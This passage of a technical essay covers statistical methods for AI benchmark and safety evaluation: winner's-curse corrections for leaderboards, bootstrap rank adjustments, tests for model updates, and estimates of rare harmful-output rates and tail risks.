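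Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid method (2024) combines the conditional interval with a simultaneous one, which limits how wide the result can be. In the last row of the table, for example, a Bonferroni interval for 20 models would run from 74.6% to 85.4%, which excludes most of the implausibly low scores. However, hybrid methods no longer control conditional coverage exactly, as Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*.

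### Holding back information from the selection

Conditional intervals get so wide in a close contest because the selection has used up most of the information. An evaluator can avoid this by holding some information back from the selection. The easiest way is to rank the models on half of the tasks and score the winner on the other half, which doesn't require a written selection rule. But the winner's interval is then about 41% wider than one computed from all the tasks, and a ranking based on half the tasks picks the best model less often.

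She can do something similar when a leaderboard publishes only each model's score and standard error. Neufeld and colleagues describe data thinning, which splits a normally distributed score Y with standard error σ into two independent scores. She draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/4. Adding it to Y/2 gives a score for ranking, and subtracting it from Y/2 gives a score for evaluation. Twice the second score is an unbiased estimate of the model's true score, with the same precision as an estimate from half of the tasks. If the models' errors are correlated, as they usually are on shared tasks, she must draw the random numbers with the same correlations.

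Bakshi and colleagues use all the data for both steps but make the selection slightly random. To pick one of p models, their method selects model j with probability proportional to

exp(Tⱼ / (τs)),

where Tⱼ is its score and s is the standard deviation of the scores across models. The temperature τ controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to q/ln p guarantees that the selected model scores at most qs below the top one on average.

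With 20 models, scores that vary by three points, and q = 1, the product τs is almost exactly one point. A model one point behind the leader then has 37% of the leader's chance of being selected, and a model five points behind has less than 1% of it.

The evaluator set these probabilities, so she knows them exactly. To build the interval, she multiplies the normal curve for the selected model's score by the probability of selecting that model at each possible score. This replaces the sharp cut-off at the runner-up's score with a gradual slope, so a narrow win no longer produces an extremely wide interval.

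In the paper's first example, the truncated-normal intervals were 496% longer than the randomised ones. One of the 20 candidates in that example has a much noisier score than the rest, so it sometimes gets selected by luck. With yes/no outcomes, which are closer to most leaderboards, the truncated-normal intervals were 70% longer when the candidates were hard to separate and 18.5% longer when they were easy to separate. With head-to-head comparisons, the figures were 102% and 30%.

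Splitting the data gave intervals about as long as the randomised ones but selected noticeably worse candidates. Bakshi and colleagues also tested the "zoom correction", a simultaneous method that Zrnic and Fithian published in 2025. Its intervals were no shorter than the randomised ones, and in the first example, when the noisy candidate was selected, they contained its true value too rarely.

Randomised selection can't correct a leaderboard after the winner has been announced, because the random draw has to happen before the announcement. It would also be awkward if the top model in a public ranking didn't have the highest score. The method makes more sense for an evaluator choosing a few models to study in depth, provided she doesn't repeat the draw until she gets the models she wanted.

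### Estimating the overstatement at each rank

Xu and colleagues correct the published ranking instead. They estimate how much the score at each rank overstates the true score on average, whichever model holds that rank. They use a form of bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data.

From a benchmark with N tasks, they draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is smaller than N. They keep all the models' results on each task together, so that models that tend to fail on the same tasks still do so in the draw. They then rank the models again. For the model that comes k-th in a draw, they subtract its score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference measures how much luck helped it in that draw. Over B draws, the correction for rank k is

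√(m/N) × (1/B) × (sum of these differences).

The corrections for SWE-bench Verified are based on 5,000 draws of 268 tasks each. The average difference for first place was about 1.5 points, and multiplying it by √(268/500), or 0.73, gives a correction of 1.12 points. The correction for second place is smaller. Because two entries tied for first at 79.2%, each gets the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, which lowers its score to 78.3%.

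The method draws fewer than N tasks to handle near-ties between models. Drawing all 500 would treat the observed gaps between models as real, although luck produced some of them. Smaller draws are noisier, so closely matched models swap ranks about as often as equally good models would. The square root then rescales the result to a benchmark of 500 tasks.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. These are six of them.

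| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
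| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 points for WildBench to 3.86 for LiveBench instruction following, and seven were larger than one point. The size of the correction depends on both the number of tasks and the leader's margin. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same numbers of tasks and models, but Telecom has a clear leader and a much smaller correction.

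The draws also show how uncertain the order is. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the draws. To form tiers, Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of each model's draws. Going down the ranking, they add models to the leading tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. The leading tier of SWE-bench Verified has 13 of the 173 entries, all of which could plausibly be sixth. If the ranges cover 99% of the draws instead, the tier grows to 29. These ranges describe the draws and have no coverage guarantee.

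Many announced records beat the previous top score by less than the correction. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

Nobody knows the true scores, so Xu and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times. They ranked the models and corrected their scores on one half, then compared the corrected scores with the same models' scores on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than they would be on a full benchmark, because a ranking based on half the tasks depends more on luck.

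Results on individual benchmarks differed from the average. After correction, the top score was still 3.2 points too high on LiveBench instruction following and 1.6 points too low on Tau2 Airline. The method is most likely to overcorrect when the leading model is far ahead and its score needs no correction. In a simulation of two models with true scores of 50% and 60%, the top score had almost no bias on 500 tasks, but the method still subtracted about 0.18 points.

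In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the average overstatement of the top-ranked model's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction removes most of the bias caused by selection, but a corrected score still contains error from testing on a limited number of tasks. The method gives no interval for that error, so an evaluator who needs one would do better to score the top-ranked model on held-out tasks.

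The method also assumes that the tasks are independent draws. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, and a model that struggles with one project may fail many of its tasks. Allowing for correlation within each project barely changed the correction for first place, but it reduced the leading tier from 13 entries to four. For Tau2 Telecom, a similar change raised the correction from 0.18 points to 1.05, but this check is rough because it uses only three groups of tasks.

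A larger benchmark reduces the overstatement itself, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the overstatement to half a point and 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

### When a search produced the winner

The bootstrap treats each entry as fixed, so it doesn't correct for lucky gains from tuning prompts or agent designs on the benchmark's own tasks before submission.

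*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures this luck in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. In a pre-registered study, the final score on the tasks used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out tasks when the loop used 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. In separate exploratory runs, most rewrites after the first made the system worse, so many of the apparent improvements were due to luck.

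SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose for this situation, starts after the search has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and gets a pool of tasks that the search never used. SIREN splits this pool into two parts many times. In each split, it gives higher weights to candidates that score better on one part, then takes the weighted average of all the candidates' scores on the other part. The final estimate is the average over all splits.

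To get an interval, SIREN estimates how much each task influences the final estimate. A task can change the measured performance in some splits and the weights in others. The method then multiplies the tasks' influences by random numbers, adds them up, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate would vary with other tasks. For a large pool, this gives valid intervals for several systems and search budgets at once, without rerunning the search. The intervals don't cover variation in the search itself, which might have produced a different shortlist.

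The weights also affect what SIREN estimates. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues make each weight proportional to exp(score/τ) with τ = 1, where scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose one candidate scores 80% and four others each score 70%. The best one gets a weight of 21.6%, barely more than an equal share of 20%, and the estimate is 72.2%. This is correct for a system that picks a candidate at random with those weights, but most developers would deploy the best one. With τ = 0.02, the best candidate's weight would be about 97%. However, the theory requires a smooth rule, so it covers always picking the top scorer only under further assumptions.

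If a developer has already chosen one candidate, testing it on tasks not used in the search is simpler. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 such tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, so 64 tasks are enough to correct an average over many studies but not to measure one improvement precisely.

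### Comparing an update with a selected model

Selection bias can make a test for improvement more conservative when the baseline is the model with the inflated score. Suppose a developer picks the best of several models on a set of tasks. The winner scores 74%, although its true accuracy is 70%. The developer then trains an update with a true accuracy of 71%. If the update doesn't benefit from the same luck, it will score about 71% on the same tasks and appear three points worse. An update that is no better than the original is even less likely to look like an improvement.

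Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, turn this into an exact test. They count the tasks that only the update gets right, b, and those that only the original gets right, c. The p-value is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, and the developer accepts the update if it is 5% or less. She accepts the update if b = 15 and c = 5, which gives a p-value of 2.1%, but keeps the original if b = 14 and c = 6, which gives 5.8%.

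Chen and Li prove that if an update is no better than the selected model, the test accepts it at most 5% of the time, given which model won. This holds however strongly the models' results on the same task are correlated. But the developer must choose the recipe for each possible update before seeing the results that decided the winner. If she looks at the winner's mistakes and trains on similar examples, the proof no longer applies. Chen and Li give an example where a choice based on those results breaks the guarantee.

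Reusing the tasks also saves money because the developer already has the original's results, so 256 new evaluations allow 256 comparisons instead of 128. But the original's luck on those tasks makes real improvements harder to detect. In Chen and Li's two prospective studies, combining reused and fresh tasks did not lead to demonstrably more accurate models than a well-calibrated test on fresh tasks with the same budget. The guarantee makes reuse safe, but whether reuse is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the developer can afford.

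The protection reverses when a developer selects failures and then tests a fix, because the selection makes the fix look more effective than it is. For the prompt from the beginning, with an observed rate of 50% and a true rate of 10%, a patch that does nothing will seem to cut the rate to about 10%. To test the patch, the developer has to run both the old and the new model on new attempts.

### What luck does to a safety leaderboard

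On a safety leaderboard that ranks models from lowest to highest attack success rate, luck makes the first model look too safe and the last look too dangerous. Suppose 20 models all have a true rate of 10%, and each faces 300 attacks with independent results. On average, the lowest measured rate will be about 6.9% and the highest about 13.4%. A reader would conclude that one model is nearly twice as vulnerable as the other, although both have the same true rate.

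If all the models face the same attacks, their results are correlated and the spread is smaller, because an unusually hard set of attacks raises every model's rate without changing the order. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern at the lower ranks, though none of the benchmarks they studied measures safety. On Tau2 Airline, the model ranked fifth of seven scored about two points lower on the half of the tasks used for ranking than on the other half.

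An evaluator could apply their bootstrap to a safety leaderboard that publishes each model's result on each attack goal. She would draw goals at random, keep all attempts at a goal together, and score each model by the share of goals it resisted. She would have to leave out any goals that were added to the benchmark because a particular model had failed to resist them. Such goals make that model look worse than models nobody had attacked in the same way, and resampling them would reproduce the bias.

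With the error rates that Timm and colleagues found for their automated judge, each additional point of true attack success adds only 0.74 points to the measured rate. Correcting for the judge therefore means dividing differences between models by 0.74, which also enlarges the differences due to luck by about 35%, so the correction for selection has to grow by the same factor. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model, which it may not be.

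The bootstrap doesn't help with models that resisted every attack. Suppose 20 models each have a true attack success rate of 0.5%. About four of them will show no successes in 300 attacks. Resampling their results will also give no successes every time, so the bootstrap can't show that they were lucky. A simultaneous upper limit still works. With no successes in 300 independent attacks, the Bonferroni-corrected 95% upper limit for one of 20 models is about 2%, so the leaderboard could print "below 2%" instead of 0%.

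Ranking models by their worst category of harm adds a second selection. If a model has a true attack success rate of 10% in each of ten categories and faces 50 attacks in each, the observed rate in its worst category will average about 17%. Picking the model with the lowest worst-category rate then biases the result downward, because the winner is likely to have been lucky in all its categories.

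*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studied this double selection in text-classification prompts. On a benchmark of toxic comments about different social groups, the best of 36 prompts raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 points. If none of the prompts had been better than the original, the best of 36 would still have shown an average gain of 2.7 points, so the 1.9-point gain is no evidence of an improvement.

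A worst-group score can also hide a real gain. On a benchmark in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. A safety leaderboard could avoid this by also reporting the change in the category that was worst before the update.

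### Submissions that nobody reports

All these corrections depend on knowing what the winner was selected from. Suppose a developer privately tests ten versions of a model on a benchmark of 500 tasks and publishes only the best score. If each version has a true score of 80% and their errors are independent, the published score will be about 82.8% on average. If the versions share half of the variance in their errors, the average overstatement falls from about 2.8 points to about 2.

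The public table contains one row for this developer, and that row would look much the same if she had submitted a single, better model. The bootstrap can re-rank only the rows in the table, so it corrects for competition among the published models but can't account for her nine others. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting and adaptive submissions among the biases that can add to the one they correct.

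Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to train on the answers, but it doesn't remove this bias, because the developer needs only the scores to choose her best version. If she can submit repeatedly and adjust each version based on the last score, she may fit the model to the hidden tasks, which adds more bias than picking the best of ten fixed versions.

The leaderboard's operator often has the missing information. If she keeps the task-level results of every private submission, she can put them back into the table before running the bootstrap. If she knows only the number of submissions, she can apply the Bonferroni correction to all of them. For 20 developers with ten versions each, correcting for 200 models instead of 20 makes 95% intervals only about 21% wider. This calculation holds only if the developers fixed their versions before seeing any scores.

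If nobody counted the private versions, or if developers adjusted their models between submissions, the operator can still score the published models on new tasks. These must come from the same source and be drawn after the developers have made their final choice. Neither the number of private versions nor how a developer chose among them can then inflate the new score. For a safety leaderboard, this means running new attacks on the exact version in the public table, including its system prompt and filters, and publishing the result even if the model's rank falls.

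## What the worst case found says about worse ones not found

The corrections so far deal with the winner's curse, which makes the worst case found look worse than it is. But the worst case in a test also tends to understate how bad the system's worst output will be over many more uses, because the worst of 1,000 outputs is usually milder than the worst of a million from the same source.

Suppose expert severities average 3 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's errors are independent and average zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 cases will have an average judge score of 7.6 and an average expert severity of 5.3. The most severe output in the pool, which may be a different case, will average 6.2, and the most severe of a million will average 7.9. Correcting 7.6 to 5.3 is right for the reported case,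 but it moves the number further from the 7.9 expected for the worst of a million uses.

### What a clean test leaves open

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through 1,000 trials without failing with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 per 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. (The two-sided version of this interval has an upper limit of 3.7 per 1,000.) An evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

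These figures assume she would recognise every failure. Timm and colleagues' automated judge missed 23.6% of successful attacks. With that miss rate, 1,000 trials with nothing flagged would give a limit of 3.9 per 1,000.

Very low rates still matter for widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

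### Estimating how often one prompt goes wrong

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once with randomness switched off, a judge model flagged 1.6% of the responses as harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, the judge flagged at least one response for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests with a flagged response rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

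Some of that increase could be false alarms, which add up over repeated attempts. Even one false alarm per 10,000 safe responses would flag 63% of requests. An expert should therefore read the flagged outputs before anyone publishes a very low rate.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushes it towards harmful responses. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by

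probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

If 200 of 1,000 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 2,000 times as likely under that version as under the original, the estimated rate for the original is (200/2,000)/1,000, or one in 10,000. In experiments, this method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

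The method can fail if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original does produce. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 samples, and half of those responses are of a kind that the unsafe version gives only once in 100,000. The estimate is still correct on average, but about 99% of the time, 1,000 samples from the unsafe version will include none of these responses, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. When one does appear, it will raise the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

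Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which can't confirm a rate of one in ten million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, which could also be estimated independently. Its method changes the model's weights to make the event more likely, and needs no initial examples of the event. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The models were small, and the events were chosen because they were easy to verify, so these results are weaker evidence about harmful behaviour in large models.

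Liu and colleagues avoid building an unsafe version of the model. They pause the original model partway through many responses, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards harm, and drop some of the others. They weight each response so that the copies don't inflate the estimate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 partial responses look dangerous, those 10 represent 1% of the probability. Expanding them to 500 copies gives each a weight of 0.00002, so if five end in harm, they add 0.0001 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased even if the method is bad at spotting dangerous beginnings, although it will then vary more.

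None of these estimates is a guaranteed limit. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a guaranteed lower limit. They search the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total can't exceed the true rate of harmful responses, because it leaves out any that the search missed.

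In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. The search established a lower limit of 4 in 10 million on the rate of harmful responses. With the same computing budget, ordinary sampling produced about 70 responses, none of them harmful, which gave an upper limit of 5.2%. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A better search can raise the lower limit, but it can't show that the remaining responses are safe.

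### How many responses before an unsafe one

Conformal prediction can also help with rare failures if the target is an outcome. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses a model will give to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. A 90% lower bound of 50 means the first unsafe response should be the 50th or later for at least 90% of prompts drawn from the same distribution.

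Many prompts produce no unsafe response before the sampling budget runs out. Davidov and colleagues treat these prompts the way survival analysis treats patients who are still alive when a study ends. They choose at random, with known probabilities, which calibration prompts to sample at length, and give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, but a model's responses to the same prompt may depend on each other.

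The test of the method used about 99,000 sentence beginnings, which a one-billion-parameter Llama model completed. An automated classifier labeled each completion as toxic or not. Coverage stayed close to the intended 90% at every budget tested.

This coverage is marginal, so it may not hold for the prompts that look riskiest. Suppose a tenth of prompts draw an unsafe response 20% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time. If the method gives the risky prompts a bound of 5 and the others a bound of 47, overall coverage is just over 90%. But the bound of 5 holds only when the first four responses to a risky prompt are all safe, which happens 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail for prompts chosen for especially low or high bounds, and suggest Jin and Ren's work as a basis for a fix.

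The fix looks feasible because the bound depends only on the prompt and so satisfies the condition on selection rules. But if the riskiest-looking prompts are in fact risky, an evaluator can run them. It takes five responses on average to get a failure from a prompt that fails 20% of the time. The conformal bound is more useful for the many prompts that nobody has time to run.

### Forecasting the worst prompt nobody tried

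Rewording a request slightly can matter more than repeating it thousands of times. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in eight million for the original and 28% for the worst rewording. The 28% is the highest of 25 estimates, so luck may have raised it. But when the team sampled directly from such rewordings, harmful responses appeared sooner.

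In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that it draws the harmful behaviour, even if it has never done so. They assume that, among the most dangerous prompts, −log p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

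| Number of prompts | Typical probability for the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

In this invented example, −log p shrinks by a third at each step. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no failures, but the forecast is for a prompt that fails once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off.

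The method fits its line to only the ten highest probabilities, so it is vulnerable to the winner's curse. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of a specific output directly from the model. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally harmful prompts tried ten times each, the ten highest observed rates would usually be 40% or more, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be even higher.

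Angell and colleagues use the distribution of estimated risks instead. If a share F of prompts have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9%, that chance is 63% for 1,000 prompts and almost 100% for 10,000. The formula predicted the worst risks well when they calibrated it on 30% of the rewordings and tested it on the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts, and the test provides little evidence about new kinds of request. If no tested prompt exceeds τ, the observed F is 100% and the formula gives a chance of zero for any n, unless the evaluator assumes something about the tail.

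### How fragile the shape of the tail is

The usual assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how scores behave above a high threshold u. If a share s of scores exceed u, the level that one score in N exceeds is about

u + σ × [(sN)^ξ − 1] / ξ,

where σ sets the scale and the tail index ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes u + σ log(sN).

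Suppose an evaluator scores 2,000 prompts and uses the top 100 scores to estimate ξ. If the true value is near zero, the standard error is about 0.1, so the 95% interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.2. The one-in-a-million score could then be anywhere from 4σ to 39σ above the threshold, before allowing for error in σ.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such estimates can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. A standard test of whether the formula fitted the data had detected no problem in the pilot.

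Bounded scores caused another false result. The toxicity classifier's scores ran from 0 to 1, and very different toxic texts all scored just below 1. Zhou's estimates of ξ on this scale were around 0.9 to 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail. After a transformation removed the upper limit, the estimates were close to zero. A severity scale from 0 to 10 has the same problem, and extrapolating on it cannot show how much worse an output could be than one that already scores 10.

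Zhou also compared pairs of models at five thresholds. One pair appeared to differ in tail shape at one threshold, but the difference disappeared at the neighbouring ones. Reporting only that threshold would have produced a false finding.

In the end, Zhou found no reliable difference in tail shape between the four models. This is weak evidence that such differences don't exist, because only one pair was similar enough in other respects for a fair comparison. But the result is a good reason to distrust a tail estimate from one threshold or a few hundred extreme scores. Jones and colleagues assume the shape instead of estimating it, so the accuracy of their forecasts depends on that assumption.

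### A frequency needs a named distribution

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's internals. They use the vocabulary of a small surrogate model to turn random numbers into short strings of text, which defines an exact distribution of prompts. They draw 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the most extreme responses, and vary those to produce 1,000 prompts whose responses are at least that extreme. They repeat this until enough prompts reach the target.

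For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. After three rounds of keeping the top tenth, about 33.5% of the prompts reached it, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one that reached the target. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

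Changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into extreme repetition was 5% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues say their figures should not be read as "estimates of deployment prevalence". The figures are suitable for comparing models on the same artificial prompts, and they measure excessive length and repetition rather than harm.

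In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate how often behaviours will occur in real use by taking random conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and having the new model write the next response. After release, they check the predictions with the same automated graders. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 that occurred at 35.2. They attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for.

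Their results also show that selected failures reveal little about how often a behaviour occurs. For behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Overall, though, assuming that rates would stay the same was about as accurate as the simulation, because many rates barely changed.

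Even a large random sample misses very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would include it less than 10% of the time.

### What to claim from the worst case

A report can describe the worst case it found, give an interval for that case, and separately estimate how often such behaviour occurs under a named distribution. For the invented example with a judge score of 8.2, it might read:

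"In this exercise, the model produced the attached transcript. We estimate that an expert would rate it at least 4.9 out of 10, using a method whose lower bounds hold for 90% of cases selected this way. Experts also read 1,000 conversations drawn at random from our October customer traffic and found no similar behaviour, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 conversations in that traffic contained it."

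The random conversations must be separate from the red-team pool, because attackers build that pool to contain failures. The evaluator also has to define "similar behaviour" before the experts start reading. If she adds a forecast for a million uses, she should state its assumptions and show how much it changes with other thresholds or prompt distributions. If she has no random sample from any source that readers care about, she should report that the frequency is unknown.
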